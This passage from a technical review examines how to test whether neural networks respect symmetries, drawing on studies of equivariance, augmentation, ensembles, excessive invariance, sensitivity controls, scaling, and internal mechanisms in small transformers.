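Transforming x by some h only reorders the copies in the average, apart from an overall h′, so F(hx) = h′F(x) for any f. Averaging therefore guarantees a pass, but it may not make the predictions useful. For the ball on the table, it turns the model that failed the test into one that passes perfectly by always predicting that the ball will stay where it is. The average prediction of a large ensemble of networks trained with data augmentation can also become equivariant, even when the individual networks are not.

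Data augmentation trains a model on much the same thing that the test measures, though it doesn't guarantee a pass. Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and compared their error there with their error in the worst orientation outside that range. For an ordinary network without augmentation, the second error was typically 12.7 times the first in two dimensions and 17.2 times in three. With rotated copies from the whole group in the training data, it was 1.06 to 1.46 times the first. A tester who saw the result with augmentation, but didn't know about the augmentation, might think the network had discovered the symmetry by itself.

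A pass is more informative when the model could have failed given its architecture, encoding and training data. Even then, the model may have learned the symmetry without learning the rest of the domain.

### Equally wrong everywhere

If a model is exactly equivariant, its error is the same size at every point of an orbit. This requires that the right answers have the same symmetry and that g′ preserves distances, as rotations do. The proof takes one line:

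‖f(gx) − f*(gx)‖ = ‖g′f(x) − g′f*(x)‖ = ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖.

The first step uses the symmetry of the model and of the right answers, and the second uses the fact that g′ preserves distances. The model's error must therefore be the same size in every orientation, whether it is small or large.

Wang tested this on clouds of points in three dimensions, using a scale on which predicting no change scores an error of 1. The equivariant model had the same error in every orientation, about 0.43. A larger network without built-in symmetry fitted the orientations in its training data at least as well but did much worse in the others. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) extends the proof to predictions any number of steps ahead and notes again that the constant error can be large.

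Equal accuracy in every orientation doesn't show that a model is equivariant, either. Suppose a model always puts the ball 1 cm too far to the right. It predicts (6, 1) where the right answer is (5, 1). After a quarter turn, it predicts (0, 5) where the right answer is (−1, 5). The error is 1 cm both times, but turning the first prediction gives (−1, 6) rather than (0, 5), so the model isn't equivariant. *Certified World Models* proves that equivariance follows only if the error would be constant along orbits for every possible set of equivariant right answers, at least for states that only the identity transformation leaves unchanged. Comparing predictions across orientations is therefore a stricter test than comparing accuracy.

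Some transformations hide more errors than others. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work this out for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, when they read values from charts. Suppose that whenever the right answer is a, the model gives e(a). The error escapes the test exactly when

e(g′a) = g′e(a),

meaning that it makes no difference whether the error or the transformation comes first. Take a model that doubles every value and reads a bar of height 20 as 40. If the tester triples the data, the model reads 120, which is three times its first answer, so it passes. If the tester instead adds 10 to the data, the model reads 60 when its first answer implies 50, and it fails. A model that adds a fixed amount to every value passes the second test and fails the first. Using both tests catches every error that consists of multiplying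 by a constant, adding a constant or both.

When the output should stay the same, g′ does nothing and the equation holds for any e, so an invariance test can't detect an error that depends only on the right answer. For example, a molecular model that doubled every energy would pass every rotation test.

The choice of transformation also matters for mixed-up category labels. Six labels can be assigned to six bars in 720 ways. A test that swaps two labels on the chart would pass 48 of these, including the correct one, while a test that shifts every label along by one place would pass only 6. On 150 charts with six categories, the swap exposed an inconsistency in 8 and the shift in 66. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a match for the ratio of 48 to 6, but that ratio compares how many assignments pass each test. If all 720 assignments were equally likely, the swap would catch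 93 percent and the shift 99 percent, so the large difference on real charts must have another cause, such as the kinds of error that the models tend to make.

A pass can still rule out a specific explanation for a model's mistakes. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) tested vision-language models on candlestick charts, which use coloured bars to show price movements. Some charts use red for a rise and others green, and swapping the convention should leave the reading unchanged. All the models passed this test but failed on the geometry of slopes, so reliance on colour didn't explain their mistakes. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise measures consistency separately from accuracy, because a language model can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

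### Ignoring changes that matter

A model is excessively invariant if its output stays the same under changes that should alter it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case. The researchers built an image classifier that could run backwards. It turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, of which 1,000 were the raw class scores and the rest had no effect on the answer. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. For a standard network that couldn't run backwards, they found similar images by searching.

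Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss for classifiers. The loss pushes a network to find features that predict the label, but not to use other features once a few predict it well. A network can come to rely on surface correlations in the same way.

Training for invariance can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits designed to ignore small changes to an image. One was mathematically proven to classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, trying to change which digit a person would see. The classifier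 agreed with the labels a group of people gave the edited images only 12 percent of the time. In further experiments, classifiers trained to resist larger changes did worse on images whose correct label had changed.

The developers had imposed an invariance that the domain doesn't have. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error this kind of mistake causes. An invariant classifier must give every pattern in an orbit the same label, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common correct label in each orbit. Suppose the question about the small grid is whether the top row is entirely black. The answer can change when the grid is rotated. It is yes for one of the four patterns with two black cells sharing an edge, and for two of the four with three black cells. An invariant rule must get at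 least one of the first four and two of the second four wrong. If all patterns are equally likely, its error is at least 3/16, or about 19 percent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives a similar bound: accuracy can't exceed 50 percent if two labels divide every orbit equally.

Later work found excessive invariance in many other models. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found continuous paths between images that look completely different to people, and a classifier's confidence hardly changed along these paths. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models had to count the legs in pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They were right 2.12 percent of the time, and 94.14 percent of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. A model that always answers "two" for a bird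 would pass any test of whether its answer stays the same when the picture is mirrored. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. The best language models of the time solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the original solution.

### Choosing a sensitivity control

A symmetry test needs a sensitivity control because invariance and sensitivity can vary independently. Chen and colleagues define invariance as the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of meaningful edits that change it. They prove that every combination of the two is possible, so a judge with perfect invariance may have no sensitivity at all.

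They then measured both rates for seven language models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. A harmless edit might change the formatting, while a meaningful one might remove the word "may". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and set the cut-offs themselves so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. At these settings, average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges would have scored well on a symmetry test alone, although they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits.

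Averaging the two rates would hide the problem, so the tester should report both. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, and both are useless. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the two separately for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures how much the score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the true caption outscores one with a wrong object, colour or number. Guessing would favour the true caption half the time.

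A badly chosen control can still miss the problem. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained networks to find minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a graph using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Attaching new material through a single link can't change which of the original links belong to the tree, because it creates no new loop through them. Attaching it through two links can create such a loop and force an original link out. These edits don't form a group of symmetries, but the same reasoning applies.

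Dong and Qin trained a network to ignore attachments through a single link. Such attachments had wrongly changed its answer in 2.91 percent of cases, and the training cut this to between 0.52 and 2.02 percent, depending on the method. Accuracy on unedited graphs of the training size hardly changed. But the network also partly learned to ignore attachments in general. When an attachment through two links changed the right answer, the network's answer now changed in only 66.0 to 79.0 percent of cases, down from 97.6 percent.

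A different control would have missed this loss. When Dong and Qin changed the right answer by lowering the weight of a link inside the original graph, the network still responded about 99.5 percent of the time. They conclude that a sensitivity control should resemble the edits that the model has learned to ignore. The task didn't require the trade-off. Dong and Qin also split each graph at every node whose removal would disconnect it, and ran a network without invariance training on each piece separately. Single-link attachments then never changed the network's answer, and it responded to 98.1 percent of the attachments that changed the right answer. The perfect invariance result came from how they divided the input, so it isn't evidence that the network had learned the invariance.

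The control should also distinguish the intended world model from the surface correlation that the tester suspects. In the small grid, a tester might add a black cell next to a single black one. This changes the right answer from no to yes, but it also changes the answer of the rule that counts black cells, so the control doesn't expose that rule. Moving one cell of a diagonal pair so that the two share an edge also changes the right answer from no to yes, but the count stays at two, so the counting rule answers yes both times and fails.

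## Do networks learn symmetries that were not built in?

A network can respect a symmetry on the kinds of input it was trained on without respecting it on other kinds. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) compare this to a child who has seen a few toys from every side but heavy furniture only from the usual angles. If the child has learned how turning an object generally changes the way it looks, they should still recognise an overturned armchair. Perin and Deny asked whether ordinary training gives neural networks the same ability.

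### A pose missing from training

One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with eight copies of every image, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The researchers removed the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5, and trained networks on 90 percent of what remained. The training data therefore contained nine digits in all eight poses and the 5 in only seven. A network could have learned from the other nine digits that rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows, and used this to recognise an upright 5.

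Perin and Deny tried three architectures: a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer; a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image; and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. All three were about as accurate on the remaining 10 percent of the images, which showed familiar digits in familiar poses, as on their training data. They were considerably less accurate on the missing pose. These results are averages over ten versions of the experiment, each with a different incomplete digit.

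Networks sometimes improve suddenly on unseen cases long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. Perin and Deny trained for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), but accuracy on the missing pose did not improve.

The 6 and the 9 are poor test cases because they look alike after a half turn. When the upright 6 is missing from the training data, the data still contains upside-down 9s that look very similar and are labeled 9. A wrong answer on the upright 6 is therefore weak evidence that the network failed to learn the symmetry.

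### Similarity can stand in for symmetry

Accuracy on the missing pose rose as Perin and Deny used more rotation angles, and with enough angles the networks recognised it. To explain this, they analysed networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity, and the architecture of an infinitely wide network determines it before training starts.

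Take one image each of two different digits, label them +1 and −1, and rotate each through N angles. Arrange the 2N images in a ring so that the two digits alternate, and assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are in the ring. If one image is missing from training, the size of the prediction error for it is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities and measures how strongly the kernel favours one pattern of labels around the ring. λ_N is the eigenvalue for the correct pattern, which alternates between +1 and −1. Angle brackets denote the average over all 2N patterns. If the error is less than 1, the prediction has the correct sign, so the method classifies the digit correctly.

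Suppose the dataset consists of a 4 and a 7, each upright and upside down, and the upright 4 is held out. The label is 1 for a 4 and −1 for a 7. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to its own upside-down copy and 0.4 to both versions of the other digit. The eigenvalue λ for the alternating pattern is the sum of each image's label times its similarity to one of the 4s, which is 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The other three patterns have eigenvalues of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.8. The inverses of the four eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25, which average 1.375. The error is the alternating pattern's inverse divided by this average, 2.5/1.375, or about 1.82. The prediction for the upright 4 is therefore 1 − 1.82 = −0.82, so it is misclassified as a 7.

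The training data included the 7 both ways up with the same label, but kernel regression doesn't learn from this that turning an image upside down preserves its label. The two 7s only move the prediction towards −1, because they resemble the missing image. If the similarity were 0.5 between a digit and its upside-down copy and 0.1 between different digits, the error would fall to 0.57 and the prediction would be 0.43, which has the correct sign.

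Generalisation therefore depends on how well separated the classes are and how densely the training data samples each orbit. With eight angles, the training images nearest the missing pose are 45 degrees away, but with 60 they would be only 6 degrees away, and a 5 tilted by 6 degrees looks almost the same as an upright one. A network can then label the missing pose correctly by interpolating between neighbouring poses, without having learned anything about rotation in general. It can reach perfect accuracy while its numerical predictions are inaccurate, since a classifier only has to choose the right digit.

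Built-in symmetry is a special case of the same formula. If the architecture treats an image and its rotated copy as identical, their similarity is 1. In the example, two of the eigenvalues are then zero, their inverses are infinite, and the error vanishes. Perin and Deny confirmed this for horizontal shifts. Their convolutional network averaged over all positions in its last layer, which guarantees shift invariance, and it made no error on the missing position. When they replaced the averaging with a fully connected layer, the network no longer generalised well.

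The formula relies on approximations for real digits because their rotated copies don't form a regular ring, but its predictions still tracked the errors of fully connected networks of ordinary width. In a smaller experiment with 13 images per digit, predicted and actual accuracy both rose gradually with the number of angles, without a sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the rule. The formula worked less well for the convolutional network with averaging, which made remarkably small errors on missing rotations even though its architecture guarantees only symmetry under shifts. Perin and Deny suspect that this network uses small-scale features that rotated copies share.

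Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that the architecture lacks. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Their theory assumes a fixed kernel, but networks in practice can learn new features, which changes which inputs they treat as similar. Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that such networks learn and extend symmetries in some cases. They also note that training networks on pairs of images related by a transformation has had some success with kinds of objects absent from training.

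### From common classes to rare ones

Many datasets contain a milder version of the missing pose, because they have thousands of examples of some classes and only a handful of others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether a network that learns an invariance on common classes applies it to rare ones. They cut down a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters from 49 classes so that the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had five. In one version, they rotated every image by a random angle. In a second they varied the background brightness, and in a third the stroke thickness.

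These changes affect every character in the same way, so a network that had learned to ignore them should do so for all classes. Zhou and colleagues transformed test images and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed. The network was less invariant on smaller classes for all three transformations. Showing the rare classes more often late in training repeats the same five images without adding new rotations of them. It made the network more invariant overall but left most of the difference between classes in place.

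Small classes had fewer characters as well as fewer transformations, so either could have caused the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore built datasets in which every class had the same number of original images, but the larger classes included more transformed copies. The trend remained, which suggests that the variety of transformations within a class matters most.

The data nevertheless contained the information needed for the rare classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network to generate transformed versions of an image without telling it the class. It learned to vary the background and the strokes realistically, even for characters from the smallest class. Training a classifier on these generated images made it more invariant on the rare classes. They did not try this with rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

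Later work on transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, suggests the same. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) compared networks trained on different sets of transformations. Networks trained on all the transformations in the target dataset reached almost 100 percent accuracy on it. The others did considerably worse, and their accuracy was lower the fewer of these transformations they had trained on. Learning to ignore additional transformations did no harm in these tests. Invariances can therefore carry over to a new dataset, but the networks did not compensate for those missing from their training.

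### What large image classifiers learn

Networks trained on large collections of photographs can become highly symmetric even when their architecture doesn't guarantee it. Gruver and colleagues compared 410 image classifiers using the Lie derivative, which measures the response to a vanishingly small transformation. At the same level of accuracy, they found no significant difference in equivariance under shifts between convolutional networks and more flexible architectures such as vision transformers, even though a convolutional filter responds in the same way wherever a pattern appears. More accurate models were more equivariant under shifts, rotation and shearing.

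This is partly because convolutional networks are less symmetric in practice than in theory. Both architectures contain layers that cause aliasing, which breaks the symmetry for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Training explains the rest. An architectural change designed to reduce aliasing lowered the equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training methods often lowered it further. One of these methods relied heavily on blending training images or pasting part of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

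Learned invariance can also be selective. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* describes a transformer for a particle physics task that became invariant to rotations in a plane but not to a much broader group of transformations.

Gruver and colleagues also took a vision transformer pretrained on photographs and trained it further on digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14 percent of the test digits. Six architectures designed for rotation had error rates between 0.68 and 2.28 percent, and the transformer beat four of them.

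These successes are consistent with the failures on missing poses. The transformer had seen the classes of digit in this test at many angles, so it never had to apply a rotation to a digit that it hadn't seen rotated that way. The Lie derivative measures the effect of tiny transformations, which barely change the image. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels, but a network could pass these tests too by responding smoothly to familiar kinds of image.

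### Invariance on unfamiliar data

A network that has learned a symmetry as a general rule should also respect it on images unlike its training data. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and even less equivariant on medical images of tissue and the retina. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

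Kvinge and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on digits, using random rotations as data augmentation, then measured how much the networks' internal features changed when images from other datasets were rotated. The features were much more invariant than those of untrained networks and nearly as invariant as those of networks with built-in rotation symmetry. This suggests that the augmented networks had learned some features that stay the same under rotation even for unfamiliar images.

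However, the augmented networks' output probabilities were the least invariant of the three, behind even those of the insensitive untrained networks. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that invariance learned from augmentation extends mildly beyond the training data, and suggest that building in the symmetry is safer when invariance is critical.

Networks can also acquire an asymmetry from earlier training. Kvinge and colleagues trained classifiers on overhead images of ships, which can point in any direction. Some classifiers started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which most objects are upright. The pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate, but their internal features were less invariant to rotation.

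Augmentation may not make a network equivariant, even on the kind of data it targets. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks that mark the outlines of objects, on images in which each object changed size independently. Training on such images helped, but the networks remained far from equivariant. Adding the equivariance error to the training loss didn't solve the problem either.

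### Ensembles can be symmetric when their members are not

In one setting, augmentation does guarantee a symmetry for every possible input. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks that started from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that if infinitely wide networks train on data augmented with every transformation in a finite group, their average prediction over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant. For example, if the networks train only on rotated photographs of clothes, the average still respects rotations of handwriting or random noise.

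*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of ordinary width and to training on randomly transformed batches. The argument relies on the fact that transforming a network's input has the same effect as rearranging its weights, apart from the matching change to the output. For example, rotating the image given to a fully connected network is equivalent to reassigning the first layer's weights to different pixels. So for every network, there is another that produces the same output from the original image as the first produces from the rotated one.

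If the starting weights come from a suitably symmetric random distribution, each network is as likely as its twin. Augmented data favors neither, so they remain equally likely throughout training, and their departures from the symmetry cancel in the average. The architecture must also be able to represent both twins. This condition fails if a convolutional network's filters are lopsided, because a turned filter may no longer fit the permitted shape.

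The cancellation doesn't make any individual network symmetric. If four networks each put all their probability on a different corner of an empty noughts and crosses board, their average treats the corners equally, but each network would fail the test on its own.

Gerken and Kessel compared individual networks with ensembles on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets whose energy stays the same when you rotate the grid by 90 degrees. For grids far outside the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across rotations by 82 percent of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by only about 0.8 percent.

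In another experiment, image classifiers were trained on pictures of clothes in 16 orientations and then tested on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave a digit the same label as the unrotated image in 15.24 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.77 for a single network trained with augmentation. A network with built-in symmetry scored 15.08 rather than 16 because rotating an image by less than a quarter turn introduces interpolation errors.

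In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, ensembles of 1,000 small networks were trained on digits and then labeled images in four orientations. On average, they gave the same label in 3.97 of the four orientations for digits and 3.89 for photographs of objects and animals. With asymmetric filters, the averages were 3.91 and 3.66, which is closer to symmetry than the theory can explain.

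The theorems hold throughout training and even before it starts, when the average output of Gerken and Kessel's infinite ensemble is zero for every input. That output is equivariant but contains no information about the input. An ensemble that passes a symmetry test may therefore have learned very little about its domain. Testing its members separately shows whether any of them respects the symmetry.

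### Does scale close the gap?

If networks learn symmetries from training examples that cover each orbit densely, more data and computing power should help them do so. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. The networks received two successive moments of a scene and had to predict the next. The rules of motion are symmetric under shifts, rotations and reflections as long as the direction of gravity is an input and turns with the scene. The paper compared an ordinary transformer with one that had these symmetries built in.

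Training compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. At every level of compute, the network with built-in symmetry had about half the loss of the ordinary transformer. Both losses fell at similar rates as compute grew, so a thousandfold increase did not remove the advantage.

Built-in symmetry had a larger advantage when data was limited and the budget was fixed, but augmentation largely closed the gap. An ordinary transformer needed no more data than the network with built-in symmetry when it saw the same scenes thousands of times, with a new random transformation each time. Augmentation made no difference when the transformer saw each scene only once.

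Brehmer and colleagues caution that they studied only one task and two architectures, and that the largest language models of the time used far more compute than their experiments, about 10²⁵ operations. Their operation counts are also idealised, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. They measured prediction loss, which doesn't show how much of a network's remaining error comes from failing to respect the symmetry.

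Other evidence on scale is mixed. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Gruver and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were more equivariant, but *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that the internal representations of larger pretrained models were generally less equivariant on one of its measures. It tested transformations including changes to colour and brightness in images and to pitch in speech. As models grow, their outputs may therefore become more symmetric without their internal representations doing so.

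None of these scaling studies removed particular combinations of object and transformation from the training data. They show how performance changes as coverage and computing power increase, which is compatible with Perin and Deny's finding that accuracy rises gradually with the number of angles. Covering every combination becomes harder as the number of symmetries grows, since ten rotations, ten sizes and ten positions give 1,000 versions of every object.

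### Testing with held-out transformations

A tester who controls the training data can hold out some transformations and check whether the network extends the symmetry to them. The tester can hold them out for every input, as Wang did by training on a limited range of orientations. But if no training input is upside down, the data contain no evidence that the same rules apply to upside-down inputs. Failing such a test therefore shows that the network doesn't extend the symmetry by default, but doesn't show that it would fail to learn the symmetry from data that contained evidence for it.

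Perin and Deny's design is more informative on this point because it holds out rotation for only one digit class, so the network still has evidence from the other digits that rotation leaves the label unchanged. A tester can also hold out a combination of transformations, for example by training on quarter turns and reflections separately and then testing on both at once.

The held-out cases should be far enough from the training data to rule out interpolation. For example, the tester could remove every 5 within 90 degrees of upright, rather than only the upright 5. The error should stay about the same across the whole gap if the network has learned the symmetry, and grow with distance from the nearest training angle if the network relies on resemblance. An identical network trained with the missing cases restored provides a baseline, since a network that still fails has some other problem.

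Leaving some transformations out of augmentation and testing on them can restore much of the evidence that augmentation removes. In the earlier example, a pass after augmentation raised the probability of the intended world model only from 0.2 to 0.21. Suppose a model relying on surface correlations passes a held-out test only 20 percent of the time, while a model with the intended world model still passes 95 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.16), or about 0.54. A model can still pass by relying on a surface correlation that is itself symmetric, such as the count of black cells in the two-by-two grid.

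## Do matching answers come from one shared internal computation?

Two programs can evaluate noughts and crosses boards using different lookup tables. One turns or reflects each board into a standard orientation and looks up its value in a table with 765 entries, one per orbit. The other has a table with 5,478 entries, one per board. If all the entries are correct, both programs give the same value for every board, so a test that compares outputs cannot distinguish them.

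Changing an entry in the short table changes the value of a whole orbit, which can contain eight boards, while changing one in the long table affects a single board. Similarly, a neural network can apply one rule to every orientation or memorise a separate rule for each. Testing on held-out transformations, such as Perin and Deny's missing poses, can expose this difference through outputs, but only on the cases the tester holds out. Some researchers have therefore looked for it inside the network.

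### Same digits, different pixels

Moskalev and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. They left out the 9 to avoid confusion with the 6. All the networks trained on randomly turned digits, but some also had rotation symmetry built in, because they reused the same first-layer weights for all four orientations and pooled the results. These networks classified 94.6 percent of test digits correctly, compared with 94.0 percent for the networks that relied on data augmentation alone.

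To compare how the networks reached their answers, the researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They rotated a digit, computed its map, rotated the map back and compared it with the original digit's map. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they share no highlighted pixels. The average was 1.00 for the networks with built-in symmetry and 0.17 for those trained with augmentation. The augmented networks gave the right answer in all four orientations but seemed to base it on different parts of the digit each time.

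The raw scores support the same conclusion. The researchers' measure of the difference in raw scores between a digit and its rotated copy averaged 98.6 for the augmented networks and zero for those with built-in symmetry. If the augmented networks had rotated every digit to a common orientation and then processed it in the same way, the scores would have matched. When digits were shifted to three positions instead of rotated, the two kinds of network were again about equally accurate (96.6 and 96.2 percent), and the augmented networks' saliency similarity was 0.57. The learned computation therefore seems to have been more consistent across shifts than across rotations.

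Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended pictures of clothes into the test digits. Even a slight blend made the augmented networks' predicted probabilities less invariant, while the networks with built-in symmetry stayed invariant. We would expect this if augmentation had produced separate rules that agree only on familiar images.

### Forcing the computation to match

The same researchers tried to close the gap by adding a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the difference between the raw scores for a digit and its transformed copy. The saliency similarity rose to 0.95, but that number reflects their choice, because they increased the penalty's weight until the similarity was at least that high. The drop in accuracy is more informative, from 94.0 to 87.9 percent for rotations and from 96.2 to 93.1 percent for shifts. But the invariance now held when the digits were blended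 with images of clothes.

They explained this drawback by analysing a linear network, f(x) = Wx. For a single image x and its transformed copy gx, training on the penalty alone removes the network's response to the difference x − gx and does not affect its response to perpendicular changes. Suppose an image has two pixels, g swaps them, and the network computes 3x₁ + x₂. Training on the penalty changes this to 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is invariant under the swap. The network's strongest response to a change of length 1 falls from √10 ≈ 3.16 to √8 ≈ 2.83.

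The proof shows only that the strongest response can't grow. In the example, brightening both pixels equally produces the same response as before. But in the real networks, the strongest response to any small change was considerably lower with the penalty than with augmentation alone. This held for rotations and shifts, and for three versions of the penalty. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the networks became invariant to one group of transformations by becoming less sensitive to changes in general, which a sensitivity control could reveal.

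### The limits of saliency maps

The figure of 0.17 depends on how the researchers made the maps. They discarded every pixel whose importance was below 90 percent of the maximum, then slightly blurred the rest. Suppose two distant pixels have importances of 1.00 and 0.89 for an upright digit, and 0.89 and 1.00 for a turned one. The cut-off reduces the similarity between the maps from 0.99 to 0, because each map keeps a different pixel. The low average may therefore exaggerate how much the networks' reasoning changed.

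Saliency maps also show where a network gets its information, but not how it uses that information. In the two-by-two grid, the rule that counts black cells and the rule that looks for black neighbours both use all four cells, so their maps could match even though the computations differ. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that naively using interpretability methods, including saliency maps, gives misleading results. The differences in raw scores don't depend on these maps, so they are firmer evidence that the augmented networks did not process every orientation identically.

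### Shared mechanisms in a small transformer

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* found more general mechanisms in a transformer with about 51,000 weights. It classified three-dimensional shapes, given as sets of points, after training on a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The transformer learned shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of size from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were harder still. On a dataset of everyday objects, shifts and changes of size needed the fewest copies.

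The researchers also tested transformations larger than any in training. They trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees and tested on 90 to 180 degrees. For shifts, they trained on up to 1.5 units and tested on 1.5 to 3, with objects at most 2 units across. For enlargement, they trained on factors of up to 1.5 and tested on 1.5 to 2. The transformer remained approximately invariant in the new ranges. All three architectures in the comparison handled enlargement best and shifts worst. One of the other two, DeepSets, which processes each point separately before adding up the results, did little better than guessing on the larger shifts. In a further test on molecules, the transformer again generalized less well to shifts than to rotations or changes of size.

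This is more extrapolation than Perin and Deny found in image classifiers, perhaps partly because of the form of the input. Rotating an image moves each stroke to different pixels, and a fully connected network has different weights for those pixels. Rotating a set of points changes their coordinates, but the transformer still applies the same weights to every point.

The researchers then looked for the mechanisms behind the invariance. A transformer's attention layer gives each point a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from every other point. These weights depend on a score for each pair of points, x_iᵀBx_j, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which rotation doesn't change. For example, the inner product of (2, 1) and (1, 3) is 2 + 3 = 5. A quarter turn moves the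 points to (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), whose inner product is also 3 + 2 = 5. The attention weights can also stay the same under less strict conditions, because they depend only on the differences between a point's scores. In the trained transformer, the weights hardly changed when the researchers rotated the shape.

The transformer appears to handle shifts by subtracting the position of one point, the landmark, from all the positions. Suppose three points lie at 2, 5 and 9 on a line. Subtracting the position of the first gives 0, 3 and 7. If all the points move by 10, subtracting the first point's new position gives the same result. This works only if the network uses the same landmark each time. In the trained transformer, attention concentrated on a single point, often the same one after a shift. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The output tended to point in the opposite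 direction to the input, so this addition amounted to a subtraction. Simplified transformers with this connection learned to be both accurate and invariant to shifts, while those without it did not.

Layer normalisation reduces the effect of changes in size. This standard step subtracts the mean of a point's features and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by the same number barely changes the result. The residual connection bypasses this step and still carries information about size. In the trained transformer, the attention layer's output was larger than the residual connection's, which reduced the effect of that information.

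These mechanisms can handle many shapes and transformations, so they are closer to one shared rule than separate features for each orientation would be. But the rule may hold only for familiar data. In a related task, the output had to rotate with the shape. One part of the attention layer would have needed a special form to respect every rotation of every possible input. The learned weights lacked this form, although the layer behaved approximately as required on the test shapes.

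### Testing hidden layers without knowing the rule

Attention weights are convenient to test because rotating the input should leave them unchanged. A hidden layer respects the symmetry if h(gx) = g′h(x), where h(x) is the layer's activation for the input x, g is the rotation of the input, and g′ is the matching transformation of the activation. For most hidden layers, the tester doesn't know g′.

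One solution is to estimate g′ from the activations. The tester records h(x) and h(gx) for many images, finds the matrix M that brings Mh(x) closest to h(gx), and treats the remaining error as the equivariance error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* credits Lenc and Vedaldi with using such fitted maps in 2015. The measured error depends on which kinds of map the tester allows. The paper describes exactly equivariant features that include squared quantities, so no matrix can relate the original features to the transformed ones. Fitted maps left errors of around 0.7 on these features, where a perfect fit would give 0.

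The paper proposes using mutual information, which requires no map. Let Y be the layer's output for a randomly chosen input and Y′ its output for the transformed input. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) measures how much knowing one output reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score is

2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

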